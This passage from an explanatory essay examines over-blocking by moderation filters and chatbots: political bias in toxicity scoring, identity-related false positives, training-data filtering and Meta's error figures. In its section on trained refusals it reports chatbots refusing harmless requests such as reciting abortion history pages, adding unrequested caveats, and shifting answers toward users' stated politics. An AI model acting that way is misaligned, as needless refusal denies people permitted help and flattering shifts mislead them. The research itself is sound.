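These percentages combine real abuse with mistakes. People may well be nastier about immigration than about interest rates, but the high figures for violent crime look suspicious. "Violence" was one of the main types of toxicity the software scored, and it is hard to discuss violent crime without describing violence. A filter that removed those posts could be removing them for their subject rather than for abuse, as Google's service apparently did with words like "weapon" in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues.

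*F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of about 1.9 million replies to political posts on X, also found that replies to the other party's posts scored slightly higher for toxicity than replies to the writer's own side. This was true of both parties. Some difference is to be expected, since Rossini found that people are ruder when they disagree. If opponents also say "you" to each other more than allies do, a model with Haiku's bias would exaggerate the difference.

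### Unequal removal and unequal error

American conservatives have complained for years that platforms censor them. This can mean that platforms remove more of their posts or make more mistakes when moderating them. People easily mistake evidence of more removals for evidence of more mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, two political sides each post 1,000 comments, and a filter removes 80 percent of the comments that break a rule and 5 percent of those that do not.

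| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 80 | 160 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 45 | 40 |
| Total removed | 125 | 200 |

Side B loses 60 percent more comments, although the filter has the same error rates for both sides and wrongly removes slightly fewer of side B's comments. A filter can also be biased when both sides lose the same number of comments. If it wrongly removed 120 of side A's acceptable comments instead of 45, each side would lose 200, but side A's false positive rate would be 13 percent while side B's would still be 5 percent.

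Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, applied a version of this distinction to 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They treated a comment as moderated if it disappeared between January and June 2018, and checked two conditions:

- Independence: P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)
- Separation: P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

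"Left" and "right" describe the video's publisher, and J stands for features that might justify removal, such as swearing, the video's dislikes, how extreme the publisher is and whether the video contained misinformation. Few comments match on every feature, so the researchers combined the features into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with those features appears under a video from a given side, and compared comments with similar scores.

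Jiang and colleagues found that comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos, but the difference was no longer significant once they compared similar comments. They concluded that the data did not support the charge of political bias.

That conclusion depends on accepting the features in J as good reasons for removal. If YouTube's filter wrongly removed harmless swearing, and people swore more under right-leaning videos, those commenters would lose more acceptable comments. The test would miss this because it treats swearing as a justification. A direct test of error would compare P(removed | left, acceptable) with P(removed | right, acceptable), which requires somebody to judge whether each removed comment broke a rule. The commenters' own politics are also unknown, since liberals can comment under conservative videos.

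A filter's error rates can differ between the two sides even if it doesn't react to politics. In the X data, about 65 percent of replies from accounts labelled Republican went to Democratic posts, while about 44 percent of replies from accounts labelled Democratic went to Republican posts. If a filter over-flags disagreement from anyone, Republicans in that collection would have the higher false positive rate simply because a larger share of their replies went to opponents.

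The clearest evidence of unequal enforcement comes from account suspensions. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports on 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags for Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. This difference in sharing remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, a check meant to address the charge that fact-checkers lean left. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) reports a similar partisan difference in X's Community Notes, where users flag misleading posts.

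The Twitter researchers say that unequal suspensions do not prove the platform is biased, but that their results do not rule out bias either. Both studies concern misinformation, so a toxicity filter could still make more mistakes about one political side.

In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, Macpherson (2025) reviewed eight years of research for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group preparing comments for a US government inquiry into platform censorship. She found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives disproportionately because of their views. However, much of the research she cites shows that right-leaning posts reach large audiences on Facebook and Twitter. This does not answer the complaint of censorship, because a platform can promote a popular conservative page and still wrongly delete its readers' comments.

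### What users report losing

Researchers can at least survey people about what was removed. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They oversampled conservatives and racial, sexual and gender minorities.

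| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 29% | 12% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

With other traits held constant, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for others and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Black respondents had significantly higher odds of losing an account than white respondents, but not significantly higher odds of losing content.

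In a second survey, people in these three groups gave 207 descriptions of what they had lost. Conservatives more often reported removals of false claims, posts about COVID-19, offensive material and nudity that broke the rules. Transgender people more often reported that a site had removed permitted material, such as information about surgery, as "adult", or had removed criticism of men or white people. Black respondents more often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and black people mostly lost permitted posts or ones in a grey area.

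Haimson and colleagues could not see the removed posts, so they had to judge them from their writers' descriptions. All four researchers say they are politically liberal, which could affect their judgment of borderline cases. One transgender respondent had written "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted. The researchers put such posts in a grey area because they regard an attack on a dominant group as different from an attack on a marginalised one. But a rule against insulting people because of their sex covers that post, whoever wrote it, so removing it under such a rule would not be over-blocking.

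The differences between the groups also rest on small numbers. Only 11 of the 100 black respondents described losing a post about racism or racial justice, and 14 of the 70 conservatives described losing a clearly false claim. Political content was the most common kind removed in all three groups, mentioned by 21 to 24 percent of each. Many of the other removals involved images or misinformation, which a toxicity filter does not assess, and respondents attributed more than a fifth of the content removals to volunteer moderators or administrators. The survey is therefore better evidence about moderation in general than about toxicity filters.

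### Political leaning in language models

An LLM's political leanings might affect how it applies a written policy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how much such leanings could change its decisions. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 invented characters. For each model, they then picked 400 characters with extreme views and had the model judge hateful content in those roles.

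Having the models play political characters hardly changed their accuracy, but it did change how readily they flagged texts. On 10,000 texts, about a fifth of them hateful, the largest Llama model flagged 36.7 percent when playing left-libertarian characters and 31.5 percent when playing right-authoritarian ones. The paper's figures for precision and for the share of hate caught imply false positive rates of about 24 and 20 percent, respectively. The model caught more hate when playing left-libertarian characters but also wrongly flagged more harmless text, much as it would with a lower threshold for flagging.

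A partisan pattern appeared when the texts attacked political groups. Civelli and colleagues used 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had all labelled as abusive. The table gives the percentage that the largest Llama model classified as abusive.

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing characters | Right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
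| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The left-wing and right-wing characters were each better at recognising abuse of their own side. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, while the smallest Llama model flagged more of everything when it played left-wing characters. Every post in this test was abusive, so the differences are all in under-blocking. The test does not show whether a right-wing character would also wrongly flag more fair criticism of Republicans, though that seems likely.

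It also does not show which way a model leans without an assigned persona, and a platform has no obvious reason to give its moderation model extreme views. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that political personas made very little difference when the material combined images with text.

The more practical worry is that a slant could enter through a prompt and go unnoticed. Assigning the characters to the three text-only models changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, so a company that checked only accuracy would probably miss the slant. To find it, the company would have to measure errors separately for posts about each party, including acceptable posts that criticise that party.

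## Over-blocking in AI chatbots

A comment filter acts on text that somebody has already written, while filtering in a chatbot can also affect what gets written. Developers can narrow what a chatbot will discuss by deleting text from its training data, by running a classifier over users' requests and the model's answers, or by training the model to refuse.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should abortion be legal?" If the developer deleted every training text that contained a sexual word, the model will have been trained on less writing by sex educators and perhaps fewer women's own accounts. It will still answer, but may leave out material, and neither the user nor the developer can easily tell what is missing. A classifier might block an answer that mentions rape or describes the procedure, because it scores such passages as sexual or violent, and the user then gets an error message. A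 model trained to refuse might say that it has no opinion, or only list the arguments on both sides.

### Text removed before training

The best-known example of the first problem is C4, a large collection of web text that Google used to train its T5 language model. Its filter used a list of mostly sexual words and ignored context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dodge and colleagues, who examined C4 in 2021, found that such lists suppress harmless text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as ordinary mentions of body parts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) adds that the C4 list removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English.

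Also in 2021, studies by Xu et al. and Welbl et al. found that "detoxified" models, which developers had altered to produce less abuse, became worse at handling minority dialects and topics. A language model learns to predict words from its training text, so it is likely to be worse at a dialect that rarely appears there.

It is hard to know how far these findings apply to current chatbots, because few developers say in detail what they remove from their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. They found no mention of a filter for harmful training text in the reports on Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, and only a couple of general sentences about one in Google's report on its Gemma models.

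Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran several known filters on web pages from 2024 and counted the sentences about named people that each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2 percent of the sentences about Western women and 2.3 percent of those about Western men, while Perspective removed only about 0.1 percent of either. Filters for writing quality removed far more, especially about men. One that kept only pages resembling those Reddit users had recommended removed 33 percent of the sentences about Western women and 45 percent of those about Western men. The paper stresses that toxicity filters removed a larger share of the sentences about women, but at least for these groups, quality filters probably shape the training data more than toxicity filters do.

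The 2026 audit compared sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures do not show how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about either group, because the comparison left out every sentence that passed all four filters.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones the filters flagged. One of these described fictional characters, including a "baby dyke" and a drag queen. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so their usual error rate may be lower. The students were also judging whether a sentence belonged in training data, not whether it was toxic, and a model may need abusive examples to learn to recognise abuse. Stranisci and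 Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic training text made models worse at detecting toxicity.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit of the second kind of filter. It covers five moderation services: Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard (a version of Meta's Llama model trained for moderation) and Claude with a short moderation prompt published by Anthropic.

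The researchers used seven datasets. Four were of the older kind and had about 544,000 texts, mostly comments and tweets. The other three had about 24,000 texts closer to what people write with AI: OpenAI's moderation test set, film plots and summaries of television episodes. For the films and shows, the researchers used age ratings as labels. They reasoned that if a film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, a summary of its plot should be acceptable too.

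They tagged the texts with nine identity groups and defined a measure of speech suppression for each:

Speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

A value of 1 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts in general. In the newer datasets, Claude wrongly flagged 24.7 percent of acceptable texts about men and about 8.34 percent of all acceptable texts, a ratio of 2.96. Perspective and Google's service return scores instead of verdicts, so for them the researchers divided median scores.

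The table gives the ratios for the three services that return a verdict. The first figure in each cell is for the older datasets and the second for the newer ones.

| Texts about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 / 5.05 | 1.33 / 1.49 | 1.35 / 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 / 2.95 | 1.41 / 0.51 | 1.47 / 1.46 |
| White people | 2.04 / 1.75 | 2.33 / 0.48 | 1.97 / 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 / 2.95 | 2.27 / 0.57 | 1.25 / 1.53 |
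| Christians | 1.23 / 1.51 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 0.93 / 1.13 |
| Other religions | 2.19 / 4.35 | 2.05 / 2.35 | 1.80 / 2.26 |
| Straight people | 1.01 / 1.98 | 1.02 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 / 1.64 | 1.42 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 1.32 |
| Disabled people | 0.72 / 2.88 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 1.28 |

Proebsting and colleagues concluded that the services suppressed speech about every group except straight people and Christians more than other speech, but their table doesn't fully support this. OpenAI's ratios for straight people and Christians are both above 1, and all three services wrongly flagged older texts about disabled people less often than average. In a regression that also accounted for a text's length and type, non-Christian religions were the only group that all five services treated more harshly. Perspective's highest ratio, 1.58 for LGBT people in the older data, was lower than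 any other service's highest, perhaps because Jigsaw had worked on this bias for years.

A high ratio does not always mean that a service blocks a large share of texts. OpenAI's ratio for men was 5.05, but its overall false positive rate was about 3 percent, so it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the acceptable texts about men. Its ratio for non-Christian religions in the older data was only 2.19, but its overall rate there was about 20 percent, so it wrongly flagged about 44 percent of the acceptable texts about those religions. The paper gives Claude's overall rate on the older data as 0.6, which must be a mistake, because with the ratio of 1.97 for white people it would mean that Claude wrongly flagged more than 100 percent of the acceptable texts about them. The paper's counts suggest a rate of about 0.3.

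The groups' texts also differ in ways other than the group they mention. The researchers found many of the films about men through Wikipedia categories such as films about kings and brothers, which may well have more violent plots than average. One of the datasets consists of Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, which help separate the effect of an identity term from that of the plot. On these sentences, OpenAI's ratio for men was zero, so the word "man" was not the cause. The ratio was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, which suggests the same bias against identity terms seen in comment filters.

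The services flagged different groups for different reasons:

- They tended to flag texts about disabled people as self-harm, and Google's service also flagged them as health.
- They flagged texts about both LGBT and straight people as sexual.
- They flagged texts about non-Christian religions as hate.
- Llama Guard flagged newer texts about men as violence, hate or sexual content.

The researchers also read 50 false positives per service from each type of data. In the older data, 42 of OpenAI's 50 and 35 of Claude's mentioned politics, though many of the texts were news comments. In the newer data, the most common theme for every service except Llama Guard was violence, usually from the plot of a film or show. A few errors were odd, such as Perspective giving one of its highest scores for an acceptable text to the summary of a Peppa Pig episode in which the children dress up as their parents.

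OpenAI's service makes similar errors with factual text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social and political topics. The service flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, mostly for violence. The flagged pages included one about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter and another about human rights in Turkmenistan. OpenAI says neutral descriptions of violence in context are acceptable, so these look like false positives.

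Over-blocking is harder to judge when the text expresses an opinion. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. All three flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" to win votes, although none of the four training-data filters had. One of the students worried that removing it would lose a political point of view, but someone else could reasonably call it an attack on immigrants. Qwen3Guard, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, also has a category for "politically sensitive" text, which accounted for 23 percent of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that had passed every training-data filter. A guardrail with such a category can block even a polite text solely because of its subject.

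### Refusals trained into the model

In 2023 Röttger and colleagues, who had earlier built HateCheck, released XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting "exaggerated safety behaviours", meaning refusals of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Researchers have since looked for less obvious kinds of needless refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026), for example, is about models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules.

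Dai and colleagues asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia pages on contested subjects and measured how often they refused. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models' rates were a little over 1 percent. Length may not be the real reason, however, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages.

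Refusals were much more common on some subjects. The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 31 percent of pages on topics that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from none to 20 percent. The whole increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which GPT-5 said contained dangerous procedural details or medical instructions. Refusals by GPT-4.1 rose soon afterwards. When the researchers sent it "History of abortion" 100 more times, it refused every time. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100 and never refused a page about skilled workers. Texas was passing a law against abortion pills that week, but the researchers found no evidence of a connection.

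Refusing to recite a page is a narrower failure than refusing to discuss its subject, and the chatbots often offered a summary instead. Tests with ordinary political requests are closer to everyday use, but their results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. The table's first column of figures comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which counted only answers that declined to help. The second comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* by Timoneda (2026), who asked whether abortion should be legal and also counted answers that set out both sides without choosing one.

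| Developer | Declined to help with a political request | Took no position on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1% (GPT-5.5) | 7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| DeepSeek | 7% (V4 Pro) | 76% (V4 Flash) |
| Google | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 100% (Gemma 4) |
| xAI | 10% (Grok 4.3) | 85% (Grok 4.3) |

Some of the models differ between the columns, but Grok 4.3 appears in both, at 10 and 85 percent. The first column is more relevant to over-blocking because only that kind of refusal leaves the user with nothing. A user who wanted a verdict but got a fair account of both sides still has most of what they need to think about the question. Even the models that rarely refused often diluted their answers when a user asked for one side of an argument, adding unrequested caveats or counterarguments in 27 to 42 percent of cases.

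The chatbots' silence on abortion is a choice by their developers, or at least a result of training, not an inability to give opinions. When Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok took a position in at least 99 percent of their answers.

Whether a chatbot answers a question can depend on the opinions the user has expressed. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user revealed a randomly assigned opinion before asking the question. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all users, but its position shifted toward theirs. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. An audit that asked the question without first stating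 an opinion would miss both patterns.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user along with political questions. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 percent. Two Llama models refused mostly on questions about Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Their refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race.

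Refusals can also depend on the language of the question and the model's country of origin. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 percent in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models' refusals of otherwise identical requests depended on whether the politics was Chinese, although these models did not refuse political requests, relative to other requests, significantly more than American models did.

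### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI revised the rules in February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model would cause significant harm. The announcement also encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, without promoting an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. So the model should not campaign for its own view on abortion, but it should help a user who wants the case for either side.

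Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and Timoneda notes that it also publishes scores for even-handedness and refusals, for its own models and for competitors'. Timoneda found the unequal treatment once a model had guessed the user's politics, but neither company's public statements on political questions explain what a model should do in that case. Governments also make demands. China requires AI-generated text to reflect "core socialist values", and in July 2025 the Trump administration said the federal government would buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral".

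These rules help decide which refusals are over-blocking. If a company tells its model not to take sides, a balanced answer about abortion follows the rule. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article on the history of abortion is much harder to reconcile with a promise that no idea is off limits, unless the article contains dangerous instructions.

Developers can reply that a chatbot's answer is the company's own product, not a user's post. A newspaper that declines to publish an editorial on abortion has not silenced its readers, and an AI company can likewise decide what its product will say. Timoneda points out that people can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position. A model also produces so many answers that a few bad ones are almost certain. Proebsting and colleagues criticize the filters but accept that companies have good reasons for caution, because chatbots have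 produced text that endangered people. A chatbot must also answer within seconds, so no moderator can review doubtful cases first, as one might on a news site.

This is a good defence of a chatbot that doesn't give opinions. It is weaker when the user supplies the ideas and only wants help with the writing, as when a novelist asks for help with a scene about a hate crime or a student wants a speech against abortion tidied up. If the chatbot refuses, they can still write it themselves, so they lose less than a commenter whose post is removed. But that may be a poor substitute for the people who rely on these tools most, such as those writing in a second language.

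## How much legitimate speech platforms remove by mistake

Premise 4 of the argument is that filters, at the scale platforms use them, remove or deter a great deal of valuable speech. Even an accurate filter can remove many acceptable comments, because abuse is rare and the filter's small error rate applies to all the other comments.

### Why rare abuse leads to many mistakes

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 comments and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are abusive. Its filter removes 90 percent of the abusive comments and 1 percent of the acceptable ones, which amounts to 9,000 abusive comments and 9,900 acceptable ones. The filter's precision, the share of removed comments that are abusive, is only 48 percent, even though it leaves up 99 percent of acceptable comments.

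The platform then raises the threshold. The filter now catches 70 percent of the abuse and flags 0.1 percent of the acceptable comments, so it removes 7,000 abusive comments and 990 acceptable ones. Precision rises to 88 percent. The filter removes 8,910 fewer acceptable comments than before, but it misses 3,000 abusive ones instead of 1,000. To prefer the old threshold, the platform would have to consider a missed abusive comment about four and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal.

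The general formula is:

Precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of abuse the filter catches, and f is its false positive rate. The table applies the same two thresholds to a million comments at different base rates.

| Share of comments that are abusive | Lower threshold: abusive / acceptable removed | Precision | Higher threshold: abusive / acceptable removed | Precision |
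|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 / 9,990 | 8% | 700 / 999 | 41% |
| 1% | 9,000 / 9,900 | 48% | 7,000 / 990 | 88% |
| 10% | 90,000 / 9,000 | 91% | 70,000 / 900 | 99% |

The number of acceptable comments a filter removes hardly changes with the base rate of abuse. Precision drops at low base rates because there is less abuse to remove. A platform with polite users can therefore have lower precision than one with rude users, even if both use the same filter. A platform can also raise its overall precision by removing a lot of easily recognised material, such as spam, without getting any better at judging arguments about religion.

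### Meta's error figures

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. That estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

In January 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports to find less serious violations, while still searching automatically for illegal content and the most serious violations. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, raised the thresholds for removal and in some cases required several reviews before removing content. It also dropped some restrictions on talk about immigration and gender.

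| Period | What Meta reported |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since the last quarter of 2024 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75 percent, on a weekly basis |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide precision above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mistakes steady, apart from a brief jump caused by a bug |
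| End of the first half of 2026 | Worldwide precision of about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram |

The second-quarter figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and the latest ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta also estimates how many acceptable posts it removes. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, Nightingale reports that the company's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 were more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, that is about 570,000 mistaken removals a day.

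Meta presents the same quarter more favourably, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced. If the total was at least 200 billion, the share was under 0.03 percent. Because nearly everything people post is acceptable, that share is close to Meta's overall false positive rate, and much lower than either rate in the example above.

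Both ways of putting it are accurate, but neither is much help in judging how often platforms mistakenly remove posts on contested subjects. Most posts on Facebook and Instagram, such as birthday greetings and holiday photos, were presumably never at risk. They make the overall rate look very low, even if many comments about abortion are removed by mistake.

The bug quickly added to these numbers. Meta said that false positives rose by more than 100 percent for "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. At the previous quarter's rate, that would be more than half a million extra mistakes per day while the bug lasted.

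### How far to trust the improvement

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the company's removals according to its policies. Sometimes two people check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. A removal counts as a mistake only if the content broke none of Meta's rules, which matches the meaning of over-blocking used here. Meta is checking its own work, so the figure will miss any misunderstanding that its reviewers and labellers share, such as the one about reports of racism on Nextdoor. The measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement actions.

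SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, attributes the claimed halving of mistakes to less proactive enforcement. Social Media Today, a trade publication, likewise points out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes.

A platform that removes 100 million posts with 85 percent precision removes 15 million of them by mistake. It can halve that number by removing 50 million posts with the same precision, or by removing 100 million with 92.5 percent precision. In the first case, though, the filter is no better at telling abuse from acceptable speech.

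Meta removed much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in that quarter, the fewest since 2018. These figures cover all of Facebook, while Meta's claim of 50 percent fewer mistakes concerns the United States, so they do not show how much of the American improvement came from removing less. Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50 percent.

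Precision is harder to improve just by removing less content, although a company can still raise it by giving up its most doubtful removals. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent, so Facebook's later figure of just over 90 percent could be a large improvement or almost none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for Instagram, where wrongful removals fell from up to 13 in every 100 removals to about 8 between the third quarter of 2025 and the middle of 2026.

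Which of these methods worked makes no difference to the people whose posts stayed up. Removing fewer posts is a legitimate way to reduce over-blocking, but it may leave more abuse on the platform.

### What happened to the abuse

Meta measures what it misses by prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment, the category most relevant to toxicity, rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly one extra view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter, but Meta said this was largely because new training and procedures changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

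Violent and graphic content rose much more. The table shows its prevalence on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
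| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta also said that its effort to reduce mistakes had caused a rise in the prevalence of violent content in the second quarter of 2025, and that it had since taken steps to counter the rise. The company therefore accepts that some violent content stayed up because it was trying to remove fewer acceptable posts. We can't tell how much from the table, because a change in labelling can raise the measured prevalence even when people see no more violence than before. In March 2026, Meta said it would also start using AI to help measure prevalence.

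Meta also loosened its rules, which now allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people that were previously banned, according to Engadget. Posts that are now permitted no longer count towards prevalence, so the figure for hateful content could stay level while users see more posts that the old rules would have banned as hateful. This may partly explain why outside estimates look so different. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers blamed the increase on both the looser rules and Meta showing people more political content.

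Social Media Today cites a 20 percent drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying as another sign of increased abuse. When a platform waits for a report, someone usually has to see the abuse first, and that person may be its target.

These changes are hard to weigh against the fall in mistakes, because Meta measures wrongful removals by number of posts and missed violations by number of views. One bullying post that a million people see adds far more to prevalence than a thousand that nobody sees.

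A better classifier can reduce both over-blocking and missed abuse, which a higher threshold alone cannot. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credited LLMs for the drop, and its overall precision did not fall. Nudity is probably easier to recognise than hatred, though, so classifiers may not improve as much on arguments.

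### LLMs in place of human reviewers

Meta had begun using LLMs in moderation by early 2025, partly to prevent mistakes. When a model was highly confident that a post broke no rule, Meta took the post out of the human review queue. The company has since given the models much more authority, a change it announced in March (Meta, 2026). By June, LLMs had replaced people on about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace's (2026) Fortune article, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta's goal was to automate 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of 2026.

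Meta says that in its latest tests the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers while finding 10 percent more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, then for every 90 posts that human reviewers correctly remove and 10 they wrongly remove, the models would correctly remove 99 and wrongly remove about nine. Precision would rise modestly, from 90 to 92 percent.

The 13 percent is also an average. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the models caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If some categories improved that much, others must have improved by less than 13 percent, and a few may have gotten worse. Toxicity and hate could be among them, because they depend more on context and tone than solicitation does.

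Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently beats the existing system. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that these include appeal decisions. Appeals should make good training data because someone has looked at those cases twice, but the models will probably also learn any mistakes that reviewers repeat on appeal.

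Some Meta employees doubt that the change is going well. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised their complaints in November, including that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and can adapt to slang and local culture.

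Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, although it disputes that cost is the reason. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have reasons to think badly of the replacement, and they are more likely to hear about its failures than its successes. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on difficult posts, and each mistake may last longer if fewer people are available to fix it. Meta has said that people will make the final decision on appeals over lost accounts, but it did not promise the same for individual posts in its announcement.

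### The election cases of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Meta wrongly restricted several political accounts shortly before elections. These cases have become prominent examples of automated censorship, but Meta did not blame toxicity filters for them.

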